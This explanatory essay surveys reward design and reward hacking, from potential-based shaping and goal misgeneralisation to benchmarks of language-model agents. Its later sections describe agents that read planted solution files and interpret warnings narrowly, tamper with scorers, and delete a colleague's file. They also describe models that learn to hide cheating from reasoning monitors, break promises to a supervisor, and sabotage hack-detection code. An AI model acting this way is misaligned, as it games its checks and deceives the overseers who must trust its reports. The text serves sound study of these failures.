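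The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. Its designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. This works against most enemies because the total damage available is limited, so the agents can earn the full reward only by destroying the other side. But one of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave Protoss soldiers alive, wait for their shields to recover and attack them again.

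In early experiments with a simpler reward, which gave no extra points for damage, the agents ran outside the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over the army and fought competently, so the rewards went up although the agents had learned only to leave the area. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

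The effect of a reward also depends on what the agent observes. To encourage exploration, a developer training an agent on Pokémon Red rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new pictures. An agent that received a list of nearby objects instead of pixels would have earned less reward from the flowers. The developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on.

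A designer therefore can't judge a reward function just by reading it. The same formula can be harmless in one environment and exploitable in another that differs only in whether targets reappear or shields recover.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Their method is *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. At each step the agent receives its normal reward plus

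$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this leaves the best policy unchanged. In an endless run with $\gamma<1$ and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't affect. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

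Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its charger, the potential is minus the distance in metres, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that never moves gets a shaping reward of $0.99\times(-10)+10=0.1$ at every step, for a discounted total of 10 over an endless run. A robot that drives straight to the charger also gets a total of exactly 10, but sooner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual steps of a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. This corrects the claim, sometimes made, that looping earns no shaping reward.

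The damage reward in StarCraft was in effect half of a shaping reward, because it gave points for damage but took none away when the enemy recovered. If the potential had been minus the enemy's total health and shields, recovery would have cancelled the points earned from damage, and the agent would have gained nothing by waiting for shields to grow back.

If runs end, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every final state, because otherwise the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ could favour some policies over others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about the environment's transitions or rewards can't rely on any other bonus of this type to preserve the best policy.

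Shaping preserves the goal set by the original reward, even if that goal is wrong. The CoastRunners team could have used shaping to guide the boat along the track, but they would first have needed to write a separate reward for winning the race.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal test for whether a proxy can lead an optimiser astray. A proxy reward $\hat R$ is *hackable* with respect to the true reward $R$ if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

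$$J^{\hat R}(\pi')>J^{\hat R}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J^{R}(\pi')<J^{R}(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then look like an improvement and be a loss. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward function gives reward only for a clean attic.

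| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |

The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would rank it below, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It still gives no reward for the kitchen, but the kitchen alone can't matter more to the owner than a room it does reward.

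The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. The first policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. The second scores 0.6 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or if the rewards are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. Potential-based shaping produces an equivalent reward, and so does multiplying the true reward by a positive number. The result follows from the geometry described earlier, in which each reward has a direction of fastest increase. If the two directions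 differ at all, then from any point with room to move in every direction, some step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

The theorem concerns whether a bad switch exists, not whether training would make it, so it is less alarming than it sounds. In the table, an optimiser that starts with the bedroom and kitchen could add the attic and improve both values. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. The later paper argues that a useful definition should cover only reasonable proxies and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the best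 one under the repaired proxy, which makes it possible for an imperfect reward to meet the standard.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from people may work better as aids to learning than as specifications to optimise.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Five years earlier, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for an agent to do something similar with a hand-written reward. The agent treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account which environment the designer had in mind.

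In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She tests her reward function only in places with dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which the function doesn't cover, and if it follows the function literally, it drives straight through.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a route $\xi$, such as its number of steps and how many cross grass or lava. The true reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where the weights $w$ measure how much Alice cares about each feature. She writes down weights $\hat w$, which may differ. Let $\hat\phi$ be the average features of the routes the robot takes when it optimises $\hat w$ in the training environment $\hat M$. The key assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces *in that environment* is good by her true standards:

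$$P(\hat w\mid w,\hat M)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\beta\,w^\top\hat\phi\right)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how competent the robot assumes she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w\mid\hat w,\hat M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^\top\hat\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice might have written. Without $Z(w)$, the robot would favour any $w$ that assigned high reward to all behaviour.

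Suppose the training yard has a 12-step route round a lawn and an 8-step route across it, with 4 of the 8 steps on grass. Each step loses 1 point, and the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a step on grass loses 2 more points or no more. Alice could have written a reward function that leads to either route, and she wrote the one that leads round. The long route is worth −12 whether or not grass matters, while the short one is worth −16 if it does and −8 if it doesn't. With $\beta=1$, the robot becomes about 98% sure that grass matters. With $\beta=0.5$, which assumes that Alice chooses reward functions less reliably, it becomes about 88% sure.

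Neither route contains lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in every term. The written reward therefore contains no information about lava, and the robot's belief about it does not change.

Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. If it thinks lava equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, the average is zero, and a robot that maximises the average still takes a short route through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with cautious planning. One cautious rule is to draw a set $W$ of plausible weights and choose the route whose worst value is highest:

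$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w\in W}\;w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

The robot takes a 14-step detour on dirt because an 8-step route with one step on lava could be worth as little as −108. The detour is worth −14 regardless of lava's value.

They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, two sensors always registered the same squares as targets during training, and the written reward used only one of the sensors. In the test, some squares registered as targets on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal agent went to those squares, while the cautious agent went to a square that registered as a target on both. In a harder version, Alice never built a lava detector and the robot had to work from raw measurements. The cautious agents did substantially better than the literal ones.

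A robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid unfamiliar gravel, even if the gravel is safe. Finding $Z(w)$ exactly would also take a lot of computation, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. Alice can give the robot better evidence by writing a separate reward for each training environment, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The robot then combines these rewards, treating each as independent evidence about what she wants.

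Inverse reward design also depends on the reward having produced good behaviour in the environment Alice wrote it for. In CoastRunners, the score produced bad behaviour even in the training environment, where the agent drove in circles. An agent using inverse reward design would have taken this circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

### Tests, rubrics and judges as rewards

Developers train language models on graded tasks such as fixing a bug or drafting a report. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Three sorts of grader are common:

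- *Tests* run the model's code and check the results. A program can pass because it works or because it contains the expected answers.
- *Rubrics* are lists of requirements, such as "gives the correct deadline", which another model checks one at a time. They leave out whatever their writers forgot or took for granted.
- *Model judges* give the whole answer a score, often after training on human preferences. They can reward features that have little to do with quality.

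*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless failure of a model judge. OpenAI built the judge to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model trained with this judge began to mention them more often. OpenAI then used that model's answers to train other models, which also began to mention them more often.

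Human judges can also reward the wrong behavior. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Many tests can be passed without solving the task, even though tests seem more objective. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which three leading models were told to pass each task's checks without solving it. The models could not see the checking code, but they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. Because they were trying to cheat, this measures how many tasks allow cheating, not how often it happens. But training repeats each task many times, and a model that finds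 a way to cheat even once is rewarded for it.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

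OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, so rates can vary widely between models from the same company. With only 25 scenarios, the small difference between Astra and Sol means little.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured one kind of cheating more precisely. They added a folder called "admin" to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, containing the task's solution and tests. A program logged any access to these files, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had looked. Five models attempted every task under five conditions. One condition gave no instruction about cheating, and the other four added a sentence or two to the prompt. The table shows the percentage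 of runs in which the agent used the planted files.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

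The first column needs a cautious reading because the notice in the folder described the files and their purpose but didn't forbid anyone to open them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That is closer to using the available files than to cheating. In the other columns, the agents had a warning. The rates are also a lower bound on all cheating, since the log doesn't show shortcuts that don't involve the planted files.

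In the second condition, the agents cheated more on harder tasks. Half of the agents that cheated did so for the first time in the opening quarter of the run, so many were not using the files as a last resort.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in the data. Agents built models to predict a number or a label from a table, and could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked. In one task the rows came in groups, like repeated purchases by the same customers. The same groups appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could score very well by looking up each group's past results. A hidden test contained only new groups, where the lookup was useless. A second task had near-copies of the test rows planted in the training data, and a third had random labels that nobody could predict.

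Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. The rate was 82.5% on the task with groups and 16.3% on the one with random labels. For six of the seven models, the record showed that the model was aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges marked as hacking.

This is a broad use of the term. The basic instructions were to get the lowest possible error, and they did not forbid looking up a group's past results. A company that wanted predictions about existing customers would find that method useful. The judges were also told to count solutions that ended up fitting the public test through ordinary tuning. So the 57.1% covers both deliberate cheating and poor statistical practice, and it isn't comparable with Gray Swan's rates.

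A model's rate of reward hacking varies from test to test, even when the tests have similar aims. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and so an honest programmer must fail, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, which gives agents easy chances to hard-code answers or edit the tests, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

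It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions, so a model's low cheating rate may be partly due to the tasks being easy for it.

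### What instructions, hidden tests and planted shortcuts achieve

An instruction not to cheat is easy to add, but its effect varies widely. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a model cheated in 80% of runs on one task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking for methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule against several kinds of shortcut, including the one with groups, lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

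The results with planted files are better. A general warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the five models, and naming the forbidden files nearly eliminated cheating. But a designer who knows about a leaked folder can delete it. The general warning is the realistic case, because designers can't name flaws that nobody has found. With that warning, models still cheated in between 11.8% and 59.8% of runs.

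Agents also got around instructions and warnings by interpreting them narrowly. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, it ran the files instead and reasoned that the instruction covered only reading. After a warning about a leak, Claude Opus 5 looked up the method in the reference solution on the grounds that a method was different from an answer.

Hidden tests catch solutions that work only on the visible examples. On *BAITBENCH*'s two number-prediction tasks, the typical error of runs that judges marked as hacking rose by about 1.0 on the hidden test, compared with 0.01 for other runs. The judges saw those results before deciding, so the gap partly reflects how they chose which runs to mark. But a hidden test can't catch an agent that copies a correct solution, because the copy passes every test. That may help explain why *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hidden tests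 added very little to detection, while a language model reading the record was highly effective in clear cases.

*Planted shortcuts* make detection automatic and almost certain. Roth and colleagues adapted the technique from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which had used it in text games, and wrote a script that adds a conspicuous folder of answers to any task in a common format. The technique is good for comparing models or prompts, but it covers only the shortcuts the designers thought of. An agent may also respond differently to a folder of answers than to an obscure bug in a scoring program.

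Repairing the environment removes the temptation to cheat rather than measuring it, and Rogero finds general agreement that this reduces cheating. It is hard to block every way of cheating, though. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain uses of the code-sharing site GitHub during training, the agents tried other commands that did the same thing.

Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning. Thaman found an explicit justification for the shortcut in 72% of the cases of reward hacking, and a monitor can look for such justifications. If developers lower the reward when the monitor flags cheating, the monitor becomes part of the reward function and another proxy that the model is trained to satisfy. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that models trained this way could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning.

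## What an agent learns from the environment it is given

A reward depends on what an agent does in training, not on why it does it. If a monitor checks all the work during training, a model that never cheats can earn the same rewards as one that avoids cheating only when monitored. The two will behave differently in a job without a monitor, but the developer cannot tell from the rewards which one training has produced.

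### Different policies with the same reward

A policy's training reward depends only on what it does in the states it reaches. Suppose ten states never come up in training, and the agent has four possible actions in each. Then just over a million policies ($4^{10}$) earn the same training reward and differ only in those ten states. Researchers call training *underspecified* when it leaves open which of several policies the agent will learn.

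The same problem can arise in situations that training does cover, because an agent can learn to rely on either of two clues that always occur together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of the disease. Chance can also affect which policy an agent learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Their accuracy was about equal on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images.

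A scorer that ignores the circumstances of an action also removes information the agent would need. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the example of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whose automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. People might welcome an action in one situation and object to it in another, but the scorer rewards it in both, so an agent trained there has no way to learn the difference.

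*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how a model's starting habits can determine which of two equally rewarded behaviours it comes to favour. Suppose a model completes a task in one way in 30% of its attempts, in another way in 10%, and fails in the rest, with both ways earning the same reward. Training reinforces successes, and three quarters of the successes use the first way, so the gap between the two widens.

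The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this under GRPO, a common training algorithm in which the model attempts each task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the average for the group, in units of the group's spread. If a behaviour occurs in a share $q$ of attempts, with an average advantage of $\bar A$, one batch of training changes its strength by

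$$\Delta\theta=c\,q\,\bar A$$

where $\theta$ measures on a logarithmic scale how strongly the model favours the behaviour, and $c$ is a constant for the training recipe. In the example, both ways of succeeding have the same advantage, so the first gets three times the push. The formula also implies that a very profitable behaviour will hardly spread at first if the model almost never tries it.

The Beam developers compared predictions of this kind with what happened in 318 training runs. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning did help predict how common it would be afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

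Developers can't rely on the main score to reveal an unwanted habit. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied four controlled environments in which language models could learn shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence in an answer or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases the main score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

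### Memorised Atari games

In the crudest case, an agent learns the particulars of its environment instead of the task. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection of old Atari console games, was originally deterministic, so the same button presses always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) discusses a program called the Brute that took advantage of this. It searched for a sequence of button presses that scored well, then replayed it without reacting to the screen. It did well on many games with only a list of presses that worked from one starting point.

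Researchers had already tried making the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, before it could play, but that replaces one predictable game with about 30 predictable ones. Machado and colleagues recommended *sticky actions* instead. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action rather than taking the new one, which delays any change of button. A memorised sequence with 10 changes then runs exactly as planned 5.6% of the time, and one with 20 changes 0.3% of the time. The Brute's scores fell sharply. An agent that watches the screen can detect a late press and correct for it.

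Sticky actions don't stop an agent from memorising the layout of particular levels. To measure this, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI created CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they report that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and that some of the gap remained even with 16,000. With enough levels, an agent does better by learning to jump over pits than by remembering where each pit is. This is the usual argument for varied training, which domain randomisation applies to robots.

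### Running past the coin

An agent can handle levels it has never seen and still have learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level, beyond the pits and enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

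Getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in all 100,000 training levels, so another million levels of the same kind would not have helped. Agents ignored the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels, or 2,000 levels, where running to the end no longer guaranteed the reward. The failure became rarer still as that share rose.

The fix was easy because the researchers knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level. A designer who hasn't noticed that the coin is always at the end has no reason to move it, and a realistic environment contains many such coincidences that nobody has listed.

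An agent doesn't necessarily correct its behaviour when it observes its reward falling. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it shared the environment with an expert that visited the spheres in that order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that player too and kept losing points, even though its observations included those losses.

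### Learning what the grader rewards

A language model trained on thousands of graded tasks may learn to work out what the grader rewards and supply it, which is a more general strategy than running to the right. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has picked up a habit of skipping difficult tests is hacking its reward, perhaps without representing a grader. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may behave impeccably wherever it expects that to score well.

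Sometimes the model's written reasoning makes the tendency obvious. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3, saved late in its reinforcement learning, reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and it may suspect a trick when a prompt tells it what the grader wants. So the researchers changed the belief through training:

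1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and some other authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.
2. They generated a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
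4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the *grader gap* is

$$\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants }f,\;D\text{ wants not-}f)\;-\;\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants not-}f,\;D\text{ wants }f)$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader over the opposing authority. The method includes an opposing authority because a model that learns only that graders like a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. In early trials without one, the method couldn't identify which authority a model had been trained to please.

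The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each version needed 36 trained copies, to cover six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some more realistic coding exercises.

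A second experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

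| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version kept its word 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only those runs would have judged it trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

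Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its rate without them, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two sets is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the authority each copy had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attributed this to weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. For one coding style, that training raised the average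 grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. This was one person's project for a training course, on a different model with a different training recipe, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

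### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Moving the coin worked because it created levels where pursuing the wrong goal earned less reward. Adding tasks doesn't penalise reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the reward on any task. Højmark and colleagues conclude that training on a wider range of tasks, the standard fix for a mistaken goal, may not work for reward-seeking.

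Training in more varied environments may make reward-seeking more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, and reward-seeking is one of these.

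Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. With 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn the tricks that work there, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. In both cases, the model can use all 10,000 attempts to practice a strategy that works everywhere.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, treats this as a race. In each environment the model's average reward is

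$$q\,r_{\text{seek}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{local}}$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts in which it reasons about the reward, $r_{\text{seek}}$ is the average reward of those attempts, and $r_{\text{local}}$ is the average reward of the rest. If the two averages start at 0.6 and 0.4, training pushes $q$ up. At the same time the model gets better at each environment in the ordinary way. If $r_{\text{local}}$ reaches 0.6 while $q$ is still tiny, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking stays rare. Suppose that reward-seeking carries over between environments and ordinary skills mostly do not. Each added environment then speeds up the first process much more than the second, and beyond some number of environments reward-seeking wins.

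The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for a model to learn it. *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight-line relationship on logarithmic scales, so every tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor. A model that almost never thinks about its grader could therefore still develop a tendency to do so if its training were varied enough. The post lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not and that ordinary skills don't improve the reward-seeking attempts.

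A reader of the post objected that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of reading instructions carefully and working out what the user wants. Varied environments favour general strategies over local tricks, and many general strategies are what developers hope for. Which general strategy spreads most depends on how much reward it earns. If the grader is always right, a model that does what the user wants scores as well, or nearly as well, as one that studies the grader, but every grading error gives the second model an advantage.

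The prediction means that variety is a poor substitute for accurate grading, not that developers should train on fewer kinds of task, which would bring back the problems of memorised levels and misplaced coins. A developer who adds thousands of hastily built environments also adds thousands of graders, and in the audit of command-line tasks described earlier, leading models passed 22% of the tasks without solving them.

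Punishing bad behaviour directly has a similar limitation. A reward-seeker that gets a low score for lying may learn only that this grader checks for lies. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from 2025 that training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well if the model was more aware of its graders during training.

### When learned cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on tests may also change how a model behaves in tasks unrelated to tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a model that had not yet had its main training as an assistant and added documents to its training data describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that everything had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement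 learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these cheats worked in them.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour also got worse, although it had not been trained to do any of those things. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding its real aims and appearing safe.

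After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats that resembled the training but continued to misbehave in some tasks where it acted as an agent. This is another case of underspecification, because "behave well" and "behave well in chats" earned the same reward.

One of the most effective remedies was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The actions and rewards were nearly the same as before, so what the model learned must have depended on what those actions meant in context. When the model cheated without permission, each reward also reinforced doing something the developers would object to, but once the prompt allowed cheating, the same action was compatible with following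 instructions.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training may reinforce the motivations behind an output as well as the output. The post uses "motivations" to mean features inside the model that influence many of its actions, and makes no claim about feelings. On this view, a developer should care which motivations are active when a model earns a reward.

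Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating, so a developer still has to repair the environment or accept a model that games its tests. Højmark and colleagues also call it a partial remedy, and cite later work in which unwanted behaviour still spread. Anthropic's experiment made cheating much more likely than normal by first teaching the model how to cheat and by choosing environments where those methods worked. The result shows what can follow once cheating becomes routine, but doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training.

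Good behaviour can generalise too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education. These situations called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction, and the models also improved in situations outside the training. If rewarding cheating can make a model worse in general, it makes sense that rewarding honesty could make it better. However, a reward-seeking model would also look honest wherever it thought honesty was being graded.

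### Does reward become the agent's aim?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that an agent trained on reward need not want reward. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the agent's network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so pressing the button strengthens those. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a rule the robot might learn, which triggers a grabbing movement when rubbish appears near the centre of its view and makes no reference to reward.

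Turner predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Theorems that guarantee an agent will learn the policy that maximises reward don't rule this out, because they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A person who knows that a drug would be intensely rewarding can refuse to try it, so the reward never changes what they want.

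The older experiments fit Turner's account well. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin that gave it reward, and the agent that followed the wrong player kept following it while visibly losing points. Both had learned habits that earned reward, and they kept those habits when the reward stopped.

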